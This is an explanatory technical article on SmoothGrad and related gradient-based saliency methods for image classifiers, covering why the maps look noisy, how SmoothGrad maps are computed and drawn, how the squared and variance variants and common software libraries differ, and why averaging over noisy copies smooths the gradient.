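# SmoothGrad and the visual evaluation of gradient sensitivity maps

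## What is a gradient sensitivity map, and why does it look noisy?

A gradient sensitivity map shows which pixels of an image, if changed slightly, would most alter the score that a classifier gives to a class such as "gazelle". Researchers use these maps to find out what a neural network responded to, for example whether it recognised an animal by its body or by the grass behind it. The plain version of the map is well known for looking like static. In *SmoothGrad* (2017), Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues at Google proposed making many copies of the image, adding random noise to each, and averaging the resulting maps. The averaged map usually looks cleaner, but it is hard to tell whether it describes the classifier more accurately, because nobody has a correct map to compare it with.

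### From a score to a picture

An image classifier takes an image x and computes a score, S_c(x), for each class c. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Most classifiers then convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, but sensitivity maps usually start from the score before that step, also known as the logit. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) justified this choice for a related technique by pointing out that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

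The gradient of S_c is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each pixel value. Each derivative is a rate. It gives the change in the score per unit of change in that pixel while all the other pixels stay as they are. Laid out in the shape of the image, these rates form the vanilla gradient map:

M_c(x) = ∂S_c(x)/∂x

A single backward pass through the network (backpropagation, which is also used in training) computes all the derivatives, so the map is quick to produce. People draw it as a heatmap, an image in which brightness or colour represents a number. A colour photograph has three values per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value of the three derivatives.

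Suppose an image has just two grey pixels, with values between 0 and 1, and the score for "cat" is

S(x) = 4x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 1

The map is (4, −0.5). Brightening the first pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 0.4, and brightening the second by the same amount lowers it by 0.05, so the heatmap shows one bright pixel and one nearly dark one. Because the score is linear, every image gets the same map. The first pixel therefore stays bright even when its value is 0 and it adds nothing to the score. The map measures sensitivity to a change, which people easily confuse with contribution to the score.

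A real classifier is far from linear. Most networks in this literature consist of layers of weighted sums followed by a ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear. The two-pixel calculation holds exactly within each piece, but the weights change abruptly at the border between pieces, where some ReLU switches on or off. The map gives the weights of a linear approximation to the score that is accurate only near the given image.

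A pixel's gradient measures how the network's output responds to tiny changes in that pixel. The 2026 textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at", which adds the assumption that pixels with large gradients matter more to the decision.

The maps carry some information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues combined them with colour segmentation to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest. Their network was trained only on class labels, and with five guesses allowed, they missed on 46.4% of the test images. The winner, which used object locations in training, missed on 29.9%. But the maps look noisy. Smilkov and colleagues show one for a gazelle and call its match with the regions a person would pick out "rough at best".

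### Three related methods

Researchers constantly compare the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad with three other methods. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed Integrated Gradients to deal with saturation, the case where a feature has already pushed the score as far as it will go. Their example is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the vanilla map gives no credit to the only input there is. Integrated Gradients takes the straight line from a baseline x′, for images usually a black one, to the real image x, and accumulates the gradients along it:

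IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂S_c(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i] dα

For the toy function with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the change in output. The values always add up to the difference between the score at the image and the score at the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

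Guided Backpropagation, introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), changes the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation lets a signal back through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass. Guided Backpropagation also blocks the signal wherever it is negative, which removes the influence of units that would lower the score. The resulting images are sharp, but they no longer show the gradient of the score. Springenberg and colleagues call the result an "imputed" version of the gradient.

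Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stops the backward pass early, normally at the last convolutional layer. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input and produces a stack of grids, called feature maps, each of which records where one filter responded. Write A_k for the k-th grid. Grad-CAM gives it a weight w_k, the average of ∂S_c/∂A_k over all grid positions, and then computes

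L_c = ReLU(Σ_k w_k A_k)

The final ReLU keeps only the regions that support the class. In the standard networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the grid has 14 × 14 cells, so the enlarged map shows soft blobs and has no pixel-level detail that could look noisy. They wanted a map that would highlight the cat for "cat" and the dog for "dog" in the same photograph, and they found that Guided Backpropagation produced nearly the same map for both.

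### Where the noise might come from

Smilkov and colleagues raise the possibility that the scattered pixels are central to the network's decision, and so are not noise, even if they look meaningless to a person. The map M_c(x) is the exact derivative, so it contains no measurement error. The dispute is about whether a large derivative at a stray background pixel means that the pixel mattered.

Their own explanation is that the derivative fluctuates at scales too small to matter. The two-pixel example shows how this can happen once it contains a ReLU:

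S(x) = 4x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 1 + 10 × ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)

When x₂ moves from 0.499 to 0.501, the score changes by less than 0.01, but the derivative for the second pixel jumps from −0.5 to 9.5. In the map, that pixel goes from nearly dark to the brightest, even though nobody could see the change in the input. A deep network has an enormous number of points where the derivative jumps like this.

Smilkov and colleagues offer a single plot as evidence. They took an image x and one random sample ε of Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01, and moved in a straight line from x to x + ε. The two end images look identical to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. At each step they recorded the derivatives of the class score with respect to the red, green and blue values of one fixed pixel. They divided each derivative by the largest entry in the whole gradient at that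 step, to make sure that the swings were large relative to the rest of the map. All three curves changed significantly along the path. SmoothGrad is based on the reasoning that if a pixel's brightness in the map depends this much on an invisible change to the image, its value at exactly x is not very informative, and a local average should be more so. The evidence is thin because the plot covers only one image, one pixel and one random direction, which is enough to show that such swings happen but not how common they are.

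*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi et al., 2017) suggests that sharp fluctuations in the gradient are very common, at least before training. Balduzzi and colleagues built networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units per layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the derivative behaved like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise. They proved that in a plain network with random starting weights, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs falls as 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers. The correlation falls much more slowly in residual networks, which have shortcuts that carry the signal past layers. With the usual normalisation and rescaling, it falls as 1/√L, and for 100 layers the theory gives 0.7 or 0.1, depending on the rescaling factor. These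 results are for untrained networks, whereas people draw sensitivity maps for trained ones, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected the effect to shrink during training.

The argument also has a gap, because shattering and the plot in the SmoothGrad paper concern how the gradient changes from one image to the next, while the grain in a map is variation between pixels within a single gradient. The two need not occur together. A linear classifier with scattered weights, for example, has the same grainy map for every image. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) connect the two in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They argue that for data such as photographs, where neighbouring pixels resemble each other, sharp changes in the network's function appear as fine grain in its gradient. To test this, they trained otherwise identical networks with a softened ReLU,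 which bends smoothly where the ordinary one has a corner. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, their measure of grain in the vanilla map fell from 0.390 to 0.202. But their conclusion is nearly the opposite of Smilkov's. They take the grain as a sign that the network relies on fine detail, in which case smoothing it away afterwards makes the map less faithful to the network.

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) complained that people had built a whole family of methods on unchecked explanations of the noise. Their own explanation is that irrelevant features pass through the network unfiltered. In a ReLU network, a pixel can have a non-zero derivative only if a chain of active units connects it to the score. If background texture activates such a chain, it will appear in the map even when it hardly affects the decision.

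To show that a map can highlight useless pixels, Kim and colleagues replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a 10 × 10 patch of random values. The patch could not have helped the network classify images, and it reduced accuracy only slightly, from 74.6% for a network trained on the originals to 73.1% for one trained on the altered images. The vanilla maps still highlighted the patch. When the researchers measured how much of each map fell there, they found a non-trivial share in the SmoothGrad maps too.

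This is good evidence that sensitivity and relevance can differ, but it does not show that the derivative was wrong. In the version of the test they measured, all the images had the same patch. Training has little tendency to shrink the weights attached to a region that never varies, so changing the patch might well have changed the score.

Kim and colleagues also outlined the object in 100 correctly classified images, then switched off intermediate activations in random order, either on the object or on the background. They measured the margin between the score of the correct class and that of its nearest rival. Switching off object activations reduced the margin much more, but by eye, background features seemed to pass through the network's filters about as often as object features. They did not count how often, so the paper's central claim rests on visual inspection. They also traced the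 gradient backwards through Inception v4, a large ImageNet network, and saw small values on irrelevant regions grow through repeated multiplication on the way to the pixels. They note that some of the noise may not correspond to irrelevant features.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) ran a cleaner test in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*. Each image had a handwritten digit that determined the class and a fixed pattern that carried no information about it, stacked in random order. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both. Shah and colleagues attribute this to "feature leakage", in which the map for one image highlights the places where the digit appears in other images of the dataset. They proved that this happens in a simplified setting with one hidden layer. So a map may highlight irrelevant pixels because the network learned to use features at those positions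 in other images.

Some of the grain may have nothing to do with learning. In *Saliency Strikes Back* (2023), Muzellec, Fel and colleagues traced a checkerboard pattern in the gradients of ResNet50, a common residual network, to max-pooling, an operation that shrinks a grid by keeping only the largest value in each neighbourhood. When the gradient is computed, max-pooling passes the whole signal back to the position that held the largest value and none to its neighbours. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar build-up of fine grain, and replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced it. When they filtered the fine detail out of the gradient, the remainder predicted the score after a small change to the image almost as well as the full gradient did. This is evidence against the idea that the decision depends on the specks.

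Training also affects how noisy a map looks. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) compare a ResNet50 trained in the ordinary way, whose map is noisy, with versions trained on images altered to cause mistakes, whose maps are sparse, with most pixels near zero. They show mathematically that, for two-layer ReLU networks, training on altered images acts much like a penalty on the summed size of the derivatives, which favours a few large derivatives over many small ones.

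Most of these explanations can be true of the same map. Pooling can add a checkerboard pattern while background features leak through, and the whole pattern can still change between two images that look alike. The explanations conflict over individual specks, because the same speck cannot both mark a pixel that the decision depends on and be a meaningless local accident. The corner patch and the two-block images show that at least some bright pixels are irrelevant to the task. For ordinary photographs, the results of Muzellec and Mehrpanah support different conclusions. The explanations also have different implications for averaging. Fluctuations that change sign between neighbouring images should cancel out, whereas a leak present in every noisy copy should remain, which would fit the share that SmoothGrad left on Kim's patch.

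In 2017, before any of the later tests existed, Smilkov and colleagues wrote that they could not determine "a priori" whether the noise reflects some truth about how networks classify or has a more superficial cause. In their conclusion, they still called the link between noisy gradients and noisy maps a conjecture, and said SmoothGrad might sharpen maps for another reason, such as random noise affecting some textures more than others.

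## How is a SmoothGrad map computed and drawn?

Smilkov and colleagues wanted to replace the gradient at a single image with its average over nearby images. Nobody can compute that average exactly, because a photograph has hundreds of thousands of input values and endless close neighbours, so they estimate it from a random sample. The user picks a noise level σ and a sample size n, and the computer then works through these steps:

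1. For every value in the image, draw a random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and add it to that value.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score for this noisy copy, with one forward and one backward pass through the network.
3. Repeat with fresh noise until there are n gradients.
4. Average the gradients entry by entry.

In symbols, where each εₖ is one draw of noise for the whole image:

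SG_c(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M_c(x + εₖ)

The class c stays fixed throughout, even if the network would classify some of the noisy copies differently. The network itself needs no change.

The two-pixel function from the previous section, S(x) = 4x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 1 + 10 × ReLU(x₂ − 0.5), shows the effect. Its derivative for the second pixel is −0.5 at x₂ = 0.499 and 9.5 at x₂ = 0.501. With σ = 0.1, noise puts the second pixel above 0.5 in 49.6% of copies in the first case and 50.4% in the second. As the number of copies grows, the average derivative approaches 4.46 in the first case and 4.54 in the second, so the difference between them falls from 10 to 0.08. The first pixel's derivative is 4 in every copy, so its average is also 4. The smoothed map therefore shows two pixels of similar brightness in both cases.

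### Choosing the noise and the number of copies

Smilkov and colleagues express the noise's standard deviation, σ, as a percentage of the image's pixel range, x_max − x_min. For an image with values from 0 to 255, 15% noise means a standard deviation of about 38 grey levels, which a person notices easily. They compared several noise levels on five photographs of gazelles, using Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier. They judged by eye that 10% to 20% noise gave sharp maps that still kept the structure of the photograph. More noise averages over a wider neighbourhood and so removes more detail. The best level varied from image to image, and they gave no rule for finding it.

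They chose n in the same way. The maps became smoother as n grew, but they saw little change beyond 50 copies.

Later papers have used similar settings. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, used 10% noise and 50 copies to make their heatmaps "more visually appealing". Those heatmaps trace a prediction back to regions of the training images. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used 20 copies and σ = 0.1. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, averaged 15 copies for a benchmark that required a map for every image in three datasets. They attribute that number to the original SmoothGrad paper, which contains no such recommendation.

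Implementations also differ in which range the noise percentage refers to. Google's code, described below, uses the difference between the largest and smallest values in the image, so a foggy photograph with values between 0.4 and 0.6 gets a fifth of the noise that a full-contrast photograph gets at the same setting. In Xplique, another explanation library, the recommended noise level is about 20% of the range that inputs can take, according to its *square grad* page. For inputs between 0 and 1, that is σ = 0.2 for every photograph. Google's code also adds the noise without clipping the result, so a pure white pixel exceeds the maximum value in about half of the noisy copies.

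Each noisy copy of the image needs its own backward pass, so a map with n = 50 takes about 50 times as much computation as the vanilla gradient. That is trivial for one image on modern hardware, but it adds up over a dataset. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, so even 15 copies of each would require nearly 20 million passes.

### Smoothing other maps, and training with noise

The procedure works for any map computed from an image, because the averaging step does not depend on how the maps are computed. Smilkov and colleagues applied it to Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation and found that it made both methods' maps look more coherent.

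With Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad again takes n backward passes. Integrated Gradients takes more computation because every noisy copy needs gradients at many points along the line from the baseline to the input. The example notebook for Google's library uses 25 points and the default 25 copies, so a single map requires 625 gradients.

Smoothing also changes the sum of the Integrated Gradients values. Because of completeness, the averaged values sum to the mean class score of the noisy copies minus the baseline's score. If noise lowers the average class score, this sum is smaller than the original image's score minus the baseline's, which is the amount the map was supposed to divide among the pixels.

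Smilkov and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the training images, an old technique for making networks generalise better. They trained networks with and without the noise, then drew maps with and without SmoothGrad, for Inception v3 and for a small network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Training with noise made the maps cleaner even without SmoothGrad. The two effects seemed to add up, and using both gave the most coherent maps.

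SmoothGrad changes the sensitivity map of an existing network, whereas training with noise produces a different network, which may rely on different pixels. Of the two, only SmoothGrad can help someone understand a classifier already in use.

### How far off is an average of 50?

Running SmoothGrad twice on the same image with different random numbers gives slightly different maps. If a pixel's derivative varies between noisy copies of the image with standard deviation s, the average over n copies varies between runs with standard deviation s/√n, so halving that variation takes four times as many copies.

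In the two-pixel example, the derivative for the second pixel is −0.5 in about half of the copies and 9.5 in the rest, so s is 5. The error in its average is 1.0 with 25 copies, 0.71 with 50 and 0.5 with 100. The true averages are 4 for the first pixel and 4.46 for the second, so the second should be slightly brighter. A little over a third of runs put them in the wrong order with 25 copies, and about 15% do with 100. So the ranking of pixels with similar values depends partly on chance at the usual settings.

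The square root also explains why Smilkov and colleagues saw so little change after 50 copies. The error is 14% of s with 50 copies and 10% with 100. A map that has stopped changing has converged to the average for the chosen σ, but this doesn't show that σ was chosen well or that a local average is the right thing to look at.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved a bound on the number of copies. Let G be an upper limit on the size of the gradient and d the number of input values. With probability at least 1 − δ, the map from n copies lies within a distance ε of the map from infinitely many copies if

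n ≥ C (G/ε)² ln(d/δ)

where C is a constant that they leave unspecified. The squared term is the 1/√n rule again, since halving ε quadruples n. The size of the image enters only through a logarithm. Inception v3 takes 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, which makes the logarithm 15.5 for δ = 0.05. For a table with 15 columns it is 5.7. At the same ratio of G to ε, then, the photograph needs fewer than three times as many copies as the table.

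A user cannot work out from the bound whether 50 copies are enough, because C is unknown and G refers to the steepest place anywhere in the network's input space. In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues needed far fewer copies than the theory predicts. They proved that SmoothGrad converges to the same answer as C-LIME, a method that fits a linear model to the network's outputs on the noisy copies, and then compared the two in tests. The results agreed closely from about 100 copies. In a separate test with about 200 copies or more, SmoothGrad's explanations for neighbouring inputs differed very little. Convergence was faster with less noise. These tests used networks with ten units per hidden layer and at most 15 inputs, such as company accounts for predicting bankruptcy, so the numbers may not carry over to photographs.

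Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, studied large image classifiers. They start from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random quantities. If one entry of a map always lies in an interval of width R, then with probability 1 − δ its average over m copies is off by at most

R × √(½ ln(2/δ)) / √m

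For δ = 0.05 and 50 copies this comes to 0.19 R, which is a weak guarantee when R is large. For gradients, the R that Binder and colleagues can prove is a product of the sizes of the weights in every layer, so it can be enormous in a deep network. They contrast this with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that pass the score backwards through the network, splitting it among the inputs at each layer. For one LRP rule, LRP-β, the provable R depends on the number of layers and the parameter β but not on the weights. The average converges as 1/√m in both cases, but with a different constant.

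To measure convergence, they took the first 1,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, averaged maps over two separate groups of 25, 50 or 100 noisy copies of each image, and measured the distance between the two averages. They used squared gradients for the gradient maps. On ResNet-50, with all averaged maps rescaled to the same overall size, the typical distance for squared gradients was 2.2 times that of LRP with β = 0 at 25 copies and 3.1 times at 100. Compared with LRP with β = 1, there was no difference at 25 copies, but the distance for squared gradients was 1.3 times as large at 100.

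These ratios grow because the two kinds of average shrink at different rates. The unscaled results hint at why. The ratio to LRP with β = 0 rose from 447 to 655 for squared gradients, but stayed close to 337 for gradients multiplied by the input, which keep their sign. Squaring probably lets the occasional copy with a very steep gradient dominate the average, in which case a squared map needs more copies than a signed one to become equally stable. This matters because the most common software squares the gradients.

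### Four different averages with the same name

The formula in the 2017 paper averages signed gradients, so a derivative of +3 in one copy and −3 in another cancel out. People usually remove the sign at some point before drawing the map, and the result depends on when they do it. Write gₖ for the derivative of one pixel in the k-th noisy copy. At least four quantities are in use:

- the absolute value of the mean, |(1/n) Σ gₖ|, which is SmoothGrad as published, with the sign dropped for drawing
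- the mean of the absolute values, (1/n) Σ |gₖ|
- SmoothGrad-Squared, (1/n) Σ gₖ²
- VarGrad, the variance of the gₖ, which measures how much the derivative changes from copy to copy

The differences are large even with four copies and three pixels:

| Pixel | Derivative in each copy | Absolute value of the mean | Mean of absolute values | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
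| B | 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 5, 0, 0, −1 | 1 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

Pixel A is the brightest in the published version and completely dark under VarGrad. Pixel B goes from dark to brightest.

The mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so SmoothGrad-Squared equals the square of the published SmoothGrad average plus VarGrad. A pixel is bright in the squared map if its derivative is large on average or varies a lot across the noisy samples. VarGrad measures only this variation, so it gives a blank map for a linear classifier, whose derivatives are constant, however heavily the classifier weights some of the pixels.

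Averaging was originally meant to cancel rapid fluctuations in the derivative, but only averaging the signed values does that. Suppose a pixel's derivative follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. In the published version, which uses the signed average, the pixel's brightness is about 0.16 s with 25 copies and 0.08 s with 100, and it keeps falling as more are added. The mean of the absolute values stays near 0.8 s regardless of the number of copies, and the mean of the squares stays at s².

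The signed average is also the gradient of a smoothed version of the model, which is not true of the version with absolute values, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The signed map therefore still shows derivatives, although of a slightly different function. This does not show that the other variants are less useful, and the squared and variance versions did best when Hooker and colleagues removed highlighted pixels and retrained the classifier.

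### What the software computes

A function named SmoothGrad may compute any of these quantities. The closest thing to an official implementation is the *Saliency Library* from PAIR, Google's People + AI Research group. By default, its smoothing function uses 15% noise and 25 copies and turns on an option called "magnitude". With this option on, the function averages the squared gradients, as shown in the part of the source code that appears in Snyk's *How to use the saliency.base.SaliencyMask function in saliency*. The default is therefore SmoothGrad-Squared, although the option's name suggests an absolute value.

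MONAI, an open-source toolkit for medical imaging, has the same three defaults, but its code adds up the squared gradients, takes the square root and then divides by n. For pixels A, B and C in the table this gives 1, 1.5 and 1.27, the same order as SmoothGrad-Squared. The square root never changes the order of individual entries, but it reduces the contrast between them and can change the order of whole pixels once the colour channels are added up. Suppose the sums of squares for red, green and blue, up to a common factor, are 9, 0 and 0 at one pixel and 4, 4 and 0 at another. The first pixel has the larger total without the root (9 against 8) but the smaller total with it (3 against 4). The development version of MONAI still squares the gradients.

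The Xplique library has the clearest solution, offering the squared version as a separate method called SquareGrad. In Captum, a library for PyTorch networks, the plain gradient method returns absolute values by default, so averaging its default maps over noisy copies produces the mean of absolute values. The gradient function in tf-keras-vis' *Vanilla Saliency and SmoothGrad* defaults to a noise level of 20% but zero noisy copies, so users get an unsmoothed map unless they request noisy copies. One example in PAIR's documentation stores its result under the name "smoothgrad_guided_backprop" but mistakenly calls the function for the unsmoothed map.

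Neither the 2017 paper nor the library's documentation makes clear which version produced the paper's figures. The paper gives the signed formula, and Smilkov and colleagues write that they published the code for their experiments. According to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, the repository dates from 9 June 2017, three days before they submitted the paper. Hooker and colleagues, however, describe SmoothGrad-Squared as an unpublished variant and as the default of the open-source code. They were in a good position to know, since one of them, Been Kim, is also an author of the SmoothGrad paper. But the default in 2018 may not have been the default in June 2017, and whoever made the figures could have switched the option off.

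PAIR's example notebook computes a vanilla map and a default SmoothGrad map for a photograph of a Dobermann and draws both with the same function. The SmoothGrad default squares the derivatives, while the vanilla map leaves them as they are. If a background pixel's derivative is steadily a tenth of the derivative on the dog, the pixel appears at 10% of full brightness in the vanilla map and at 1%, nearly black, in the SmoothGrad map. The background looks cleaner because of the squaring, not the averaging. If the 2017 figures came from the same defaults, some of the improvement they show is this contrast effect. A fair comparison would square the vanilla map too, or take the square root of the smoothed one.

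### Turning the numbers into a picture

The computation gives three numbers per pixel, one for each colour channel, but a heatmap needs a single number. One function in PAIR's library sums the absolute values of the channels and draws the result in shades of grey. Another sums the signed values and draws the result on a two-colour scale. A pixel with derivatives 3, −3 and 0 gets a 6 from the first function and a 0 from the second. Simonyan's rule of keeping the largest absolute value would give it a 3.

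According to Smilkov and colleagues, whether to keep the sign of the derivative depends on the images. MNIST digits are always white on black, so a positive derivative always means that adding white at that spot would support the class. In photographs, the same object can be lighter or darker than its surroundings. Suppose a toy classifier recognises a ball by its contrast with the background. The ball is one pixel with value b, the background is nine pixels with mean value g, and the score is 10 × |b − g|. Brightening a dark ball on a light background reduces the contrast, so the ball's derivative is −10. For a light ball on a dark background, it is +10. The sign depends on whether the ball is lighter or darker than the background, but the ball matters equally in both photographs. The absolute value of its derivative is 10 in each, compared with about 1.1 for each background pixel.

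For ImageNet, Smilkov and colleagues found that taking the absolute value of the gradient gave clearer pictures, but the viewer can no longer tell whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

Smilkov and colleagues noticed that a few pixels have much larger gradients than the rest, and that these outliers can leave a map almost entirely black. For example, a map might have 10,000 pixels, of which 50 have the value 50 and the others are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the brightest shade represents 50, a pixel with a value of 0.5 appears at 1% brightness, too dark to see. Capping all values at the 99th percentile, the value that only 1% of the pixels exceed, fixes this. Here the cap is about 0.995, so the same pixel appears at about 50% brightness.

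Capping makes the map readable but hides how much the outliers differ. In the example, values of 1 and 50 become the same shade of white, even though the score is fifty times as sensitive to one pixel as to the other. In a map for Inception v3, the cap turns about 900 pixels the same white. Brightness can only be compared within a map, because PAIR's drawing functions rescale each map separately after capping. A network that barely responds to any pixel can therefore produce a picture as bright as one from a network that responds strongly.

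The last choice is whether to multiply the map by the image. Multiplying makes sense for a linear score such as 4x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 1, where the product for the first pixel, 4x₁, is exactly what that pixel adds to the total. Smilkov and colleagues observe that multiplied maps tend to look simpler and sharper, but that the sharpness may come from the photograph. If the derivative is 1 at every pixel, the map has no structure. Multiplying it by a picture that is black on the left and white on the right produces a crisp edge, which a viewer could easily mistake for something the network detected.

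Multiplication also erases some objects from the map. If black has the value 0, the product for a black pixel is 0 whatever its derivative. In the toy classifier with a black ball on a white background, the ball's derivative of −10 becomes 0 and each background pixel keeps its 1.1, so the map highlights everything except the ball. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline has the same problem, because it multiplies by the pixel's distance from the baseline.

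The effect depends on how pixels are coded, which is an arbitrary convention. PAIR's notebook codes them from −1 to 1, so black is −1 and medium grey is 0. Under that coding, the derivatives in the toy example are half as large, −5 for the ball and 0.56 for each background pixel. Multiplying by the pixel values gives 5 and 0.56, so the black ball becomes the brightest part of the map. A medium-grey ball would vanish instead. Smilkov and colleagues did not settle on one convention and showed their comparisons both with and without the multiplication.

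## Why does averaging over noisy copies clean up the map?

As the number of noisy copies grows, the signed SmoothGrad map approaches the gradient of a blurred version of the class score. Small, rapid fluctuations in the score can be steep enough to dominate the vanilla gradient, but blurring flattens them almost completely. Averaging can therefore remove grain from the map. However, the resulting map describes the blurred score rather than the one the classifier computes, and the two may differ a lot at the usual noise levels.

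### The gradient of a blurred score

To blur the class score, replace its value at each image x with its average over noisy copies of x:

S̃_c(x) = E[S_c(x + ε)]

Here ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and E is the average over all possible draws. This blur averages the scores of similar images, whereas blurring the finished heatmap in an image editor would average neighbouring pixels.

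If x changes by a small step, the blurred score changes by the average of the changes in S_c at all the noisy copies. Dividing by the step and letting it shrink turns these changes into derivatives:

∂S̃_c(x)/∂x = E[M_c(x + ε)]

The right-hand side is the average that SmoothGrad estimates. The argument swaps the order of a derivative and an average, for which Sarpong and Commey require that the gradient grow no faster than a polynomial. The score must also be continuous. A ReLU network meets both conditions. Its score is continuous because its linear pieces join up, and its gradient is bounded because there are finitely many pieces.

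Smilkov and colleagues described their method as smoothing the gradient with a Gaussian kernel, which is equivalent to taking the gradient of the smoothed score. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, write it as a convolution, the standard term for this kind of sliding average. For a given classifier and image, σ alone determines the map that SmoothGrad converges to.

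For a ReLU network, the average over noisy copies converges by the law of large numbers because the gradient is bounded, though *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) still treats convergence as unclear. The paper's other concern, that the smoothed gradient may not faithfully represent the original, is harder to dismiss.

The derivative of a single ReLU with input z is 0 when z is negative and 1 when z is positive. Blurring turns this derivative into Φ(z/σ), the probability that the noisy input is positive, which rises gradually from 0 to 1 as z increases. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. A whole network has no such simple formula, because the noise is distorted by the time it reaches the deeper layers. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) softens the on/off switching inside the network directly, which avoids repeated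 sampling, and also combines this softening with SmoothGrad.

Averaging can only remove grain that differs from copy to copy, so a linear classifier with scattered weights keeps all of its grain.

### A ripple that averages away

A function of a single pixel shows the effect in numbers:

S(x) = x + 0.01 sin(500x)

The score rises steadily with x and has a ripple of height 0.01 on top. The score's gradient is 1 + 5 cos(500x), which swings between −4 and 6. The ripple hardly affects the score, but it repeats every 0.013 units, so it is steep enough to dominate the gradient.

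Noise with σ = 0.01 shifts the angle 500x by a standard deviation of 5 radians, and a full cycle is 6.3 radians. The noisy copies therefore land on crests and troughs about equally often. The exact average of the gradient is

1 + 5 e^(−(500σ)²/2) cos(500x)

With σ = 0.01 the exponential factor is e^(−12.5), and the ripple in the average shrinks from 5 to about 0.00002. It fades slowly at first and then very fast:

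| Noise level σ | Ripple left in the expected gradient |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 4.4 |
| 0.002 | 3.0 |
| 0.005 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.00002 |

An actual map doesn't get this close, because it averages a limited number of copies. The gradient varies between copies with a standard deviation of 5/√2, or about 3.5. With 50 copies, the random sampling error is 3.5/√50, or 0.5, which is almost all of the remaining error. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 1,250 copies.

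The smoothed gradient predicts the effect of large input changes better than the vanilla gradient does, but it is worse for tiny ones. At x = 0 the vanilla gradient is 6, so it predicts that raising x by 0.1 will raise the score by 0.6. The smoothed gradient predicts 0.1, and the true change is about 0.097. But if x rises by only 0.001, the score rises by 0.0058, which is closer to the vanilla gradient's prediction of 0.006 than to the smoothed gradient's 0.001.

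The squared and variance variants keep the ripple that the signed average removes. With σ = 0.01, the mean of the squared gradients is 13.5 at every x, of which the steady slope contributes 1 and the ripple 12.5. VarGrad gives 12.5, and the mean of the absolute values is about 3.2. For a pixel with the same steady slope and no ripple, these three numbers would be 1, 0 and 1.

Squared maps can still look smoother than the vanilla map. The squared vanilla gradient of the rippled pixel ranges from 0 to 36, depending on the exact value of x. Averaging 50 squared gradients gives 13.5 with a sampling error of 1.6. A group of pixels with similar ripples would look like random speckle in the vanilla map and an evenly bright patch in the squared map. The patch is less noisy, but much of its brightness comes from fluctuations that hardly affect the score.

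### A straight line through the scores

The blurred gradient can also be calculated from the scores alone, with no backward pass. If the classifier tends to give higher scores to the copies in which noise happened to brighten a pixel, that pixel has a positive value in the SmoothGrad map. Agarwal and colleagues derive the exact relationship from Stein's lemma, a standard result about Gaussian variables. Write a = x + ε for a noisy copy, Σ for the covariance matrix of the noise and cov(a, f(a)) for the list of covariances between each input value and the score f(a). Then

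expected SmoothGrad map = Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a))

When the noise is independent and equally strong in every pixel, as it usually is, each entry of the averaged map equals the covariance between that pixel's value and the score, divided by σ².

The same expression solves the regression problem in C-LIME, a simplified version of the explanation method LIME. C-LIME uses least squares to fit a linear function w·a + b to the scores of the noisy copies, weighting each copy equally. Setting the derivatives of the squared error to zero gives Σw = cov(a, f(a)), so the fitted slopes w are the expected SmoothGrad map.

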